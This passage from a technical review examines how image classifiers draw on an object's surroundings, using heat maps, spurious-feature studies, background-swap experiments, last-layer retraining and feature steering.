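One reply is to measure which pixels affect each location, for instance with the gradient of w_dog · h(i) with respect to the image. If the leash's pixels barely affect the features at the head, the leash adds little dog evidence there. Another is to use a network with small receptive fields. Brendel and Bethge showed in 2019 that networks can classify ImageNet well from small patches while largely ignoring how the patches are arranged. In such a network, the score for a patch that doesn't include the leash can't depend on the leash.

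Some popular attribution methods introduce additional errors. Grad-CAM extends class activation maps to other kinds of network by replacing the class weights with gradients averaged over all locations. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, yet most CAM-based methods still gave that part positive scores. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM applies the averaged gradient everywhere, including at locations whose own gradient is zero. With global average pooling and a linear head, the gradient is w_k/N at every location, so averaging does not change it.

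### Hiding the object and reading the map again

Masking part of the image shows how much of the heat depends on that part. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the linear heads of five ImageNet networks at each location separately and recorded which class had the highest logit there. He then covered the object's bounding box and repeated the procedure. The table gives the share of images in which at least one background location named the correct class:

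| Network | Object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT (transformer) | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In the transformers, hiding the object removes more than half of these hits, so much of the heat outside the object had probably spread from it. In ResNet-50, most of the hits remain. If each of 49 locations were assigned one of the 1,000 classes at random, the correct class would appear in about 5% of images, so the surroundings alone seem to carry evidence for the class.

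The covering itself may cause some hits, however. In one photograph of a garden spider, the locations on the web were classified as "spider web", but some switched to "garden spider" when Karjauv covered the spider. He then had an image generator remove the spider and fill in the web. The web locations were still classified as "spider web", but some switched again when he covered the same area. There was no longer a spider to hide, so the covering must have caused the switch.

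The local scores also show that surroundings can decide a label through the weights of other classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel, MaxViT labelled 23.3% of images correctly, but in 56.9% the correct class ranked first in at least one location. In many of the mislabelled images, the rest of the picture presumably outweighed the object. The comparison overstates the effect of the surroundings, because the correct class has many chances to rank first when each location is scored separately. For the whole image, the correct class was among MaxViT's top five 49.2% of the time.

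Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, had done a similar test on a transformer. They took the dot product of each image patch's final features with all the class weight vectors and counted how often the correct class scored highest. This happened for 72% of patches on the object and 56% of patches in its surroundings. After they removed the object's patches from the input, the rate for the surroundings was still 39%. When they removed the surroundings instead, the rate for the object fell to 45%.

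They conclude that the class weight vectors have incorporated context. The experiment shows that the surroundings are enough to produce features aligned with the class weight vector. But the earlier layers may have turned evidence from the surroundings into dog features before the comparison, in which case the context is in the features. This network's head also takes only a separate "class token" as input, which collects information from the patches, so the patch scores don't add up to the logit as they do with average pooling.

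Vilas and colleagues also blocked attention between patches, so that no patch could use information from the others. The rate over all patches fell from 61% to 0.12%, about the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A patch's score in this network therefore depends almost entirely on other patches. But blocking attention is a drastic change for a network trained with it, so the result may overstate this dependence.

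Researchers also use masking to compare attribution methods. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports that covering the regions its maps highlight lowers accuracy more than covering those highlighted by Grad-CAM and two related methods. If the covered areas are equally large, this suggests that its maps highlight more important regions, but it doesn't show that the remaining regions are unimportant. Region-CAM is also designed to outline objects accurately, which is a different goal from finding everything that affects the score. For example, a map that outlined a dog perfectly would leave out a leash that contributes to the score.

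### Images that raise a class score

Heat maps explain one photograph at a time. To find out what raises a class score in general, researchers have also generated images that score highly for that class. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms. The researchers suggest that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

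The arms in the images show that the network associates arms with dumbbells, but we can't tell from the images how much an arm adds to the score. We also can't tell whether the head has a weight on a separate arm feature or the extractor has merged arms and dumbbells into one feature.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the features of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They took the features at one random location in each of a million images, arranged them on a plane so that similar ones were close together, divided the plane into cells and generated an image for the average of the features in each cell. They then calculated how much each average contributes to a class's logit. This is straightforward in the last layer before the head because the logit is linear in that layer's features.

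The atlas for "snorkel" showed ocean and colourful masks, and fish also made a strong contribution. Comparing two similar classes brought out further differences:

- "Wok" had noodles where "frying pan" did not, probably because the training photographs of woks more often included noodles.
- "Scuba diver" had a round, shiny, metallic shape that the network associated most strongly with "steam locomotive". It seemed to use this feature to detect air tanks.
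- "Great white shark" shared a feature with "baseball", apparently because red stitching resembles white teeth and a pink mouth.

Only the noodles are clearly context. The other two are cases in which one feature responds to different things that look alike.

Carter and colleagues tested these associations by pasting small pictures into photographs. Adding a small baseball changed one photograph's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark". For ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, the label changed to the intended class about two times in five. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that the patches weren't just covering the original object. The patches were chosen by hand for one network, so the success rate doesn't measure how common such associations are.

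The atlases also suggest how context could enter the features. In a middle layer, sand and water appeared separately, and both contributed strongly to "sandbar". In the last layer, they appeared together in one image. If the extractor merges the two, no new head can separate them. But each location in a later layer covers more of the picture, so a single location may simply contain both.

*UNBOX* (2026) looks for what activates a class and describes it in words and generated images, without access to the network's weights, features or training data. For a ResNet-50, water, waves and marine animals often activated "snorkel" even when there was no snorkel. This agrees with the atlas of a different network seven years earlier, which suggests that the association comes from ImageNet's photographs. *UNBOX* also found that scenes of typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible.

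### Sorting a class's features into core and spurious

If the leash is bright on a heat map, the heat may come from a leash feature or from a dog feature whose activation has spread there. Checking which features contribute most can help tell these apart. The contribution of location i is a sum of terms w_kj h_j(i)/N, one for each feature j, so we could find the feature with the largest term and look at other images that strongly activate it. Zhou and colleagues (2015) ranked features by class weight. For "lakeland terrier", important features detected dog faces and body fur, and for "living room" they detected sofas, tables and fireplaces.

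Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this on a large scale. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. They ranked each feature by its weight for the class times its average value over the training images that the network assigned to that class. For each of the top five features of a class, crowd workers saw the five images that activated the feature most, along with heat maps and versions of the images altered to increase the feature. Five workers judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled the feature spurious.

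The study found that 160 of 1,160 features were spurious, and that 93 of 232 classes had at least one spurious feature. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. It found 630 spurious features among 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious.

The altered images helped when a heat map was ambiguous. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, but increasing the feature made the wires stand out. Still, workers would probably label a dog feature "core" even if leashes also activated it weakly, so the counts can miss context that affects the score through features labeled core. The counts also cover only five of the 2,048 features in each class weight vector.

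*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the labelling task to an AI model. The model receives rows of chest X-rays in which highlighted patches show where one feature from a sparse autoencoder is most active. It rates the feature from 0 (evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (spurious, such as a chest drain or a pacemaker). This makes it practical to check far more features than people could. But the model judges by where the highlights fall, so features that include information from the surrounding area could mislead it too.

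Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of features instead. For each training image of class k, they multiplied every feature by its class weight, which gives a list ψ whose entries add up to the logit without the bias. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these lists vary most within the class. If v is one of these directions, with length 1, and ψ̄ is the average list, the contribution of that component to an image's logit is

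α = (sum of the entries of v) × v · (ψ − ψ̄)

The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up to the logit.

For example, suppose "hummingbird" has a weight of 3 on a bird feature and 1 on a feeder feature. The bird feature is 1 in every hummingbird image, and the feeder feature is 2 in 15% of them and 0 in the rest. The weighted features are (3, 2) with a feeder and (3, 0) without, and they average (3, 0.3). Only the second entry varies, so v = (0, 1). This component contributes 1.7 when there is a feeder and −0.3 when there isn't, and the constant is 3.3.

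Neuhaus and colleagues then followed these steps for every ImageNet class, again with a network trained to resist small changes:

1. Take the 128 components that vary most.
2. For each one, start from a grey image and change it to maximise the component's contribution.
3. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
4. Show a person the generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heat maps for all of them.
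5. Mark the component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training images consistently contain that thing, and the heat is mostly off the object.

The labelling took about 13 hours and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them all, which left 322 in 233 classes. For a different robust network, which Singla and Feizi had used, the five top-ranked features for "hummingbird" showed similar images and did not include the feeder, while the top five components did.

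However, principal components show only what varies within a class. If every hummingbird photograph included a feeder, the feeder's contribution would be part of the constant, and no component would reveal it. Ranking features by their average contribution, as Singla and Feizi did, could still find it.

To check the components, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show the spurious feature without the class object. Four networks labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

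For each of 100 spurious features, they collected 75 such photographs and measured how well a network's class probability separates them from real images of the class. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The network they had analysed scored 0.630, and ViT-B, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, scored 0.850. These scores are probably lower than they would be for typical photographs of feeders or graffiti, because every photograph had to fool at least two of four chosen networks, including the one they had analysed.

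Pretraining ViT-B on ImageNet-21K, where bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes, raised its score to 0.917. The extra classes may have helped, but so may the additional images.

Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logits, without retraining. This raised the score of the network they had analysed from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. At least some of the context in this network must therefore be separable from the evidence for the class object, so a different head could ignore it. A transferred version of the same correction raised the score of the ViT-B trained on 1,000 classes only from 0.850 to 0.859. Either the ViT-B's features separate context from object less well, or the directions found in the first network don't transfer well.

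## Experiments that change the image, the features or the head

Heat maps and rankings of features show what contributes to a score on existing photographs, but they can be wrong about how the score would change if something in the photograph, such as a leash, were removed. To test the effect of such changes, researchers have changed the background behind an object, replaced the linear head while keeping the features, and edited the features directly.

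### Objects on near and far backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds of images in ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and tested classifiers on the results. In one set of images the new background suits the object's class, and in another it is random, so it carries no information about the label. The difference in accuracy between the two sets, called the background gap, measures how much a classifier gains from a suitable background. Both sets contain pasted objects, so flaws in the pasting largely cancel out. The classifiers depended on the background and could also classify images from the background alone.

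Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, gradually vary the mismatch between object and background. To build their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, they removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with an image generator and checked each result by eye. For each background, they ranked ImageNet's classes by distance from the removed object's class and pasted in objects from across the ranking. In the main experiment, 35 networks classified about 954,000 composites.

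Bersch and colleagues computed the distance from class weight vectors. For each of ten ImageNet networks, they took 1 minus the cosine between each pair of rows of the head, then put the results on a common scale and averaged them. In an image of a farmyard that originally contained a hen, another bird would be a near object and a television probably a far one.

Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs. On backgrounds without any object, six representative networks averaged 13.3% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Across all 35 networks, about 25% of the wrong predictions from backgrounds were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, 8.9 times the 2.9% that Bersch and colleagues found after shuffling the class labels.

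On the composites, accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points from the nearest classes to the farthest, and by 9 to 19 points depending on the network. Some of this could be because the far objects happened to be harder to recognise on any background. After adjusting for each object's size and position, and for the average difficulty of each background and cutout, the average fall was 9.9 points, so most of the decline seems to depend on the pairing of object and background.

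However, accuracy tended to rise with distance for 76 of the 260 backgrounds in the main experiment. These were more often human surroundings, such as roads and rooms, while the steepest declines came mostly from nature scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they didn't test this.

### Is the distance circular?

Measuring distance with class weight vectors is potentially circular, because the networks under test use such vectors to classify. Some decline follows from the arithmetic of a linear head. Suppose every class weight vector has length 1, and the empty farmyard's feature vector is 10 times w_hen. The farmyard then gives "hen" a logit of 10. A class whose weight vector has a cosine of 0.3 with w_hen gets 3, and a class with a cosine of −0.05 gets −0.5. If the evidence from a pasted object simply adds to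 these values, an object from the nearer class starts with a logit 3.5 higher than an object from the farther class. The same arithmetic would push wrong guesses from backgrounds towards neighbouring classes.

Bersch and colleagues checked whether the result depends on reusing particular heads. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points in the eight tested networks that had contributed to the distance, 17.2 points in six related networks that had not, and 13.3 points in 21 networks from other families.

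They also ranked the composites by the rows of one head at a time. For seven of the eight contributors, the decline averaged 11.4 points with the network's own head and 11.1 with the others' heads. ResNet-101 declined by 24.3 points with its own head and by only 10.9 with the others. But its head also produced an average decline of 20.5 points in the other 34 networks, so ResNet-101 is not specially matched to its own rows.

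These checks rule out a match specific to a network and its own head, but not the arithmetic above, because different networks arrange their rows in similar ways.

The kind of distance turned out to matter more:

| How the classes are ranked | Fall in accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Rows of the ten original heads | 14.5 points |
| Rows of a new head on DINOv1 features | 8.1 points |
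| Rows of a new head on DINOv2 features | 10.2 points |
| Rows of a new head on MAE features | 12.5 points |
| Similarity of the classes' images in DINOv2 features | −2.2 points (a rise) |

DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE were trained without labels, and Bersch and colleagues trained the new heads for them with ImageNet labels. The two DINOv2 rows of the table use the same features, but only the distance between class weight vectors gives a decline without a recovery. When image similarity is used instead, accuracy falls at first and then recovers. Accuracy also recovers in most networks when distance is measured between class names in CLIP's text model, and WordNet distances produce a U-shaped curve.

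Accuracy falls steadily when the distance reflects how classifiers separate the classes, as we would expect from the arithmetic of a linear head. The claim that recognition gets worse as a scene becomes stranger in meaning is therefore too broad.

### What a new background leaves open

Accuracy on new backgrounds doesn't reveal whether the context is in the class weight vectors or in the features.

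Bersch and colleagues compared the features of each image patch in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with the class weight vectors, as Vilas and colleagues did. In some misclassified composites, the features of many patches matched the pasted object's class, but the network predicted another class. The head receives only the class token, and in these cases the token moved towards the object's class until the second-to-last block and away from it in the last one. The error therefore arose at least partly before the head computed its scores.

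This applies to a minority of the errors. Most of the extra errors at large distances occurred in images whose patches contained little evidence of the object. When the patches did indicate the object, its class was still among the token's top five in 98.7% of cases, usually in second place. A different head might have classified some of those images correctly, but only an experiment on the head could test this.

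### Keeping the features and replacing the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran that kind of experiment. They started with Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. They trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the dataset and tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group:

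| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the label | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The second and third networks recognise birds almost as well as the first once the background is removed. So their features contain good evidence about the bird, even when every training image showed the bird against its usual background.

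The network in the last row could not have learned to link water with water birds during its training on grey images, yet it loses 20 points of accuracy when real backgrounds appear. A background can apparently lower accuracy just because it is unfamiliar clutter, or because of what the network learned in its earlier training on ImageNet. So when an experiment changes only the image, a loss of accuracy on new backgrounds doesn't establish that the training labels gave the background a weight.

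To test the weights, Kirichenko and colleagues used a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the biased data.
2. Discard the linear head and freeze the feature extractor.
3. Take held-out images and select equally many from each group, so that water and land are equally common behind both kinds of bird.
4. Train a new head on the features of these images, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
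5. Repeat with ten random balanced selections and average the weights.

In the earlier example of a noisy dog feature and an independent leash feature, balancing makes leashes equally common with and without dogs. The ideal leash weight then drops from 2.63 to zero.

| Dataset | Spurious cue | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Mean, old head | Mean, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
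| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (text) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the head stops using a cue that usually helps. On Waterbirds, the new head does about as well on the worst group as the network trained from the start on balanced backgrounds. It also slightly beats Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels and reaches 91.4% worst-group accuracy.

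This is the strongest evidence so far that class weight vectors themselves can encode context. On Waterbirds, another head on the same features can largely ignore the context and still recognise the object, which was the opening section's test. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how a network weights its features, not in the features themselves.

They also report that the logits on Waterbirds are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. If so, the background mostly adds its own contribution and doesn't change how the network processes the bird. But additivity alone wouldn't show that the weights encode the context, because a background that raises "water bird evidence" by a fixed amount would produce the same sums.

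### How far the result extends

The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, and this could explain why its features were so good after training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious cue, and the bottom half showed the object that defined the class. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new head could identify the object almost as well as a network trained without the cue.

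When the cue always matched, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new head still did well when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. So if a cue is perfectly reliable and much simpler than the object, the extractor may not learn enough about the object for any head to use.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on a network trained on ImageNet, using the swapped backgrounds from Xiao and colleagues. A new head trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 images correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds and 86% of objects on random backgrounds. Heads trained on images with random backgrounds did significantly better on both, and lost little accuracy on ordinary photographs. Retraining the head can therefore remove some of an ImageNet network's dependence on backgrounds.

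Texture seems to be different. On images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, the original ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Training only a new head on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, about a fifth of the improvement from training the whole network on those images, which raised it to 81.4%.

High worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that a head ignores the cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data, among other things. They conclude that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Both can be true because a cue can shift scores without changing any decisions.

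Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a new head on held-out images worked much better than training it on images the network had already trained on. Neural collapse may explain this, because training images with nearly collapsed features give a new head little information about which directions to avoid.

Later research supports the main result. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and others found in 2022 that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist spurious cues. In 2023, Qiu and others removed the need for balanced groups by giving more weight to held-out images with a high loss.

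### Splitting a class's weights between object and companions

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with one known cue. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) instead uses ordinary photographs from COCO-Stuff, which has 171 categories and several labels per image. About 2,200 training images contain skis and a person, but only 29 contain skis without a person.

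To find the most affected pairs of categories, they first divided the average probability that a classifier gave each category in images with a companion category by the average in images without that companion. The ratio was 2.3 for skis with a person and 7.4 for a skateboard with a person. They chose the 20 categories with the highest ratios.

Their method splits the feature vector into two halves, x_o for the object and x_s for its surroundings, and splits each class weight vector in the same way:

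z_k = w_o · x_o + w_s · x_s

If a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces x_s with its recent average and leaves w_s unchanged. The network then has to learn to recognise the skis through w_o. The method also gives these rare images a higher weight in the loss. For all other training images, and for every test image, the network uses both halves.

On test images without the usual companion, mean average precision rose from 24.5 to 28.8 out of 100 (this measure is high when images with the object rank above those without it). On images with the companion, it barely changed, from 66.2 to 66.0. Heat maps from the two halves differed as intended. For "car", the first half highlighted the car and the second half highlighted the road.

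About three quarters of the total improvement came from skis (2.8 to 27.0), skateboards (14.8 to 34.4) and baseball gloves (12.3 to 34.0), while seven of the 20 categories got slightly or moderately worse. The test set has only nine images of skis without a person, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, point out, so the figure for skis is very uncertain.

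The small number of such images also exaggerates the gap between 24.5 and 66.2. Suppose that every image of skis scores above some threshold, and so do 100 images without skis. With the 984 test images that show skis and a person, 91% of the images above the threshold show skis. With the nine that show skis alone, only 8% do, even though the classifier separates the ski images from the rest equally well in both cases. Comparing two methods on the same test images avoids this problem.

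Kim and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. They confirmed the improvement on COCO-Stuff (from 23.9 to 28.1), on a dataset of clothing attributes, and on UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual places. On a fourth dataset, of animal attributes, they found a slight loss where Singh and colleagues had reported a gain. The improvement on COCO-Stuff required both parts of the method. Splitting the features alone gave 23.6, and raising the loss weights alone gave 24.0.

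Singh and colleagues also report that the cosine between w_o and w_s fell from 0.21 in the standard classifier to 0.17 with their method, as evidence that the halves capture distinct information. Kim and colleagues also found a decrease, from 0.08 to 0.04. But this cosine has little meaning, because it matches the weights in the two halves by position, and features at the same position are unrelated. Reordering the features in one half, along with their weights, would change the cosine without changing the classifier's predictions.

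This experiment can't separate weights from features as cleanly as training a new head can, because the second stage of training changes the whole network. It does show that a classifier can get better at recognising an object alone while still benefiting from the things that usually appear with it. The best classifier for ordinary photographs may well keep some weight on context.

### Adding and removing directions

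Instead of training a new head, we can remove a concept vector c from the features and see what happens to the score. If c has length 1, removing it replaces h with h − (c · h)c. The class score without its bias then becomes

w · (h − (c · h)c) = (w − (w · c)c) · h

Removing a direction from the last feature vector therefore has the same effect as removing it from every class weight vector. The result depends on how well the concept vector isolates the concept. With the "dog" weights of 3 for dog evidence, 2 for fur and 1 for leash, removing a pure leash vector, (0, 0, 1), leaves (3, 2, 0), as intended. Removing a leash vector that also contains dog evidence, (0.6, 0, 0.8), leaves (1.44, 2, −1.08). This cuts the weight on dog evidence by about half and makes a leash count against "dog".

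Edits in earlier layers can reveal more, since the rest of the network then processes the change. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) made such edits in LLaVA-Next, a language model that converts images into tokens and processes them together with the words of the prompt.

They first trained probes to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the average features of the image tokens. The probes did about as well as linear classifiers on the features of dedicated image networks. For the edits, they added the difference between the average features of two classes to every image token, then asked the model about the image. For example, after an edit towards "pizza", the model described hay bales on a farm as a picnic. The edits worked best in the early and middle layers.

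Rajaram and colleagues distinguish the features that probing finds from those that work for this kind of editing, which is called steering. They don't report comparing the two sets of vectors directly, but we should expect them to differ, because the probe's weights are a filter and a difference of class averages is a pattern.

Probes could read the class from layers throughout the model, but steering became less effective in later layers. Setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected how coherent the model's descriptions were. This suggests the model has finished using the image tokens by then, although a coherent description can still be wrong.

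They also tried steering with the language model's own class weight vectors. Its linear head has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so they subtracted the row for one class name from the row for another and added the result to the image tokens. This worked no better than adding random vectors, which shows that a vector that scores a class in the last layer may be useless for producing that class elsewhere in the network. The rows may still contain information about the classes, because they score the model's final features, whereas the edits changed image tokens in earlier layers.

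The directions that work may also carry context. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of a pot on a stove towards "groom", the model described a man in a suit and tie at a podium, about to give a speech, and didn't mention a wedding. Suits are common in photographs of grooms, so a difference of class averages would include suits too. This is a single selected example, and the experiment didn't measure how much of each vector came from the class and how much from its usual surroundings.
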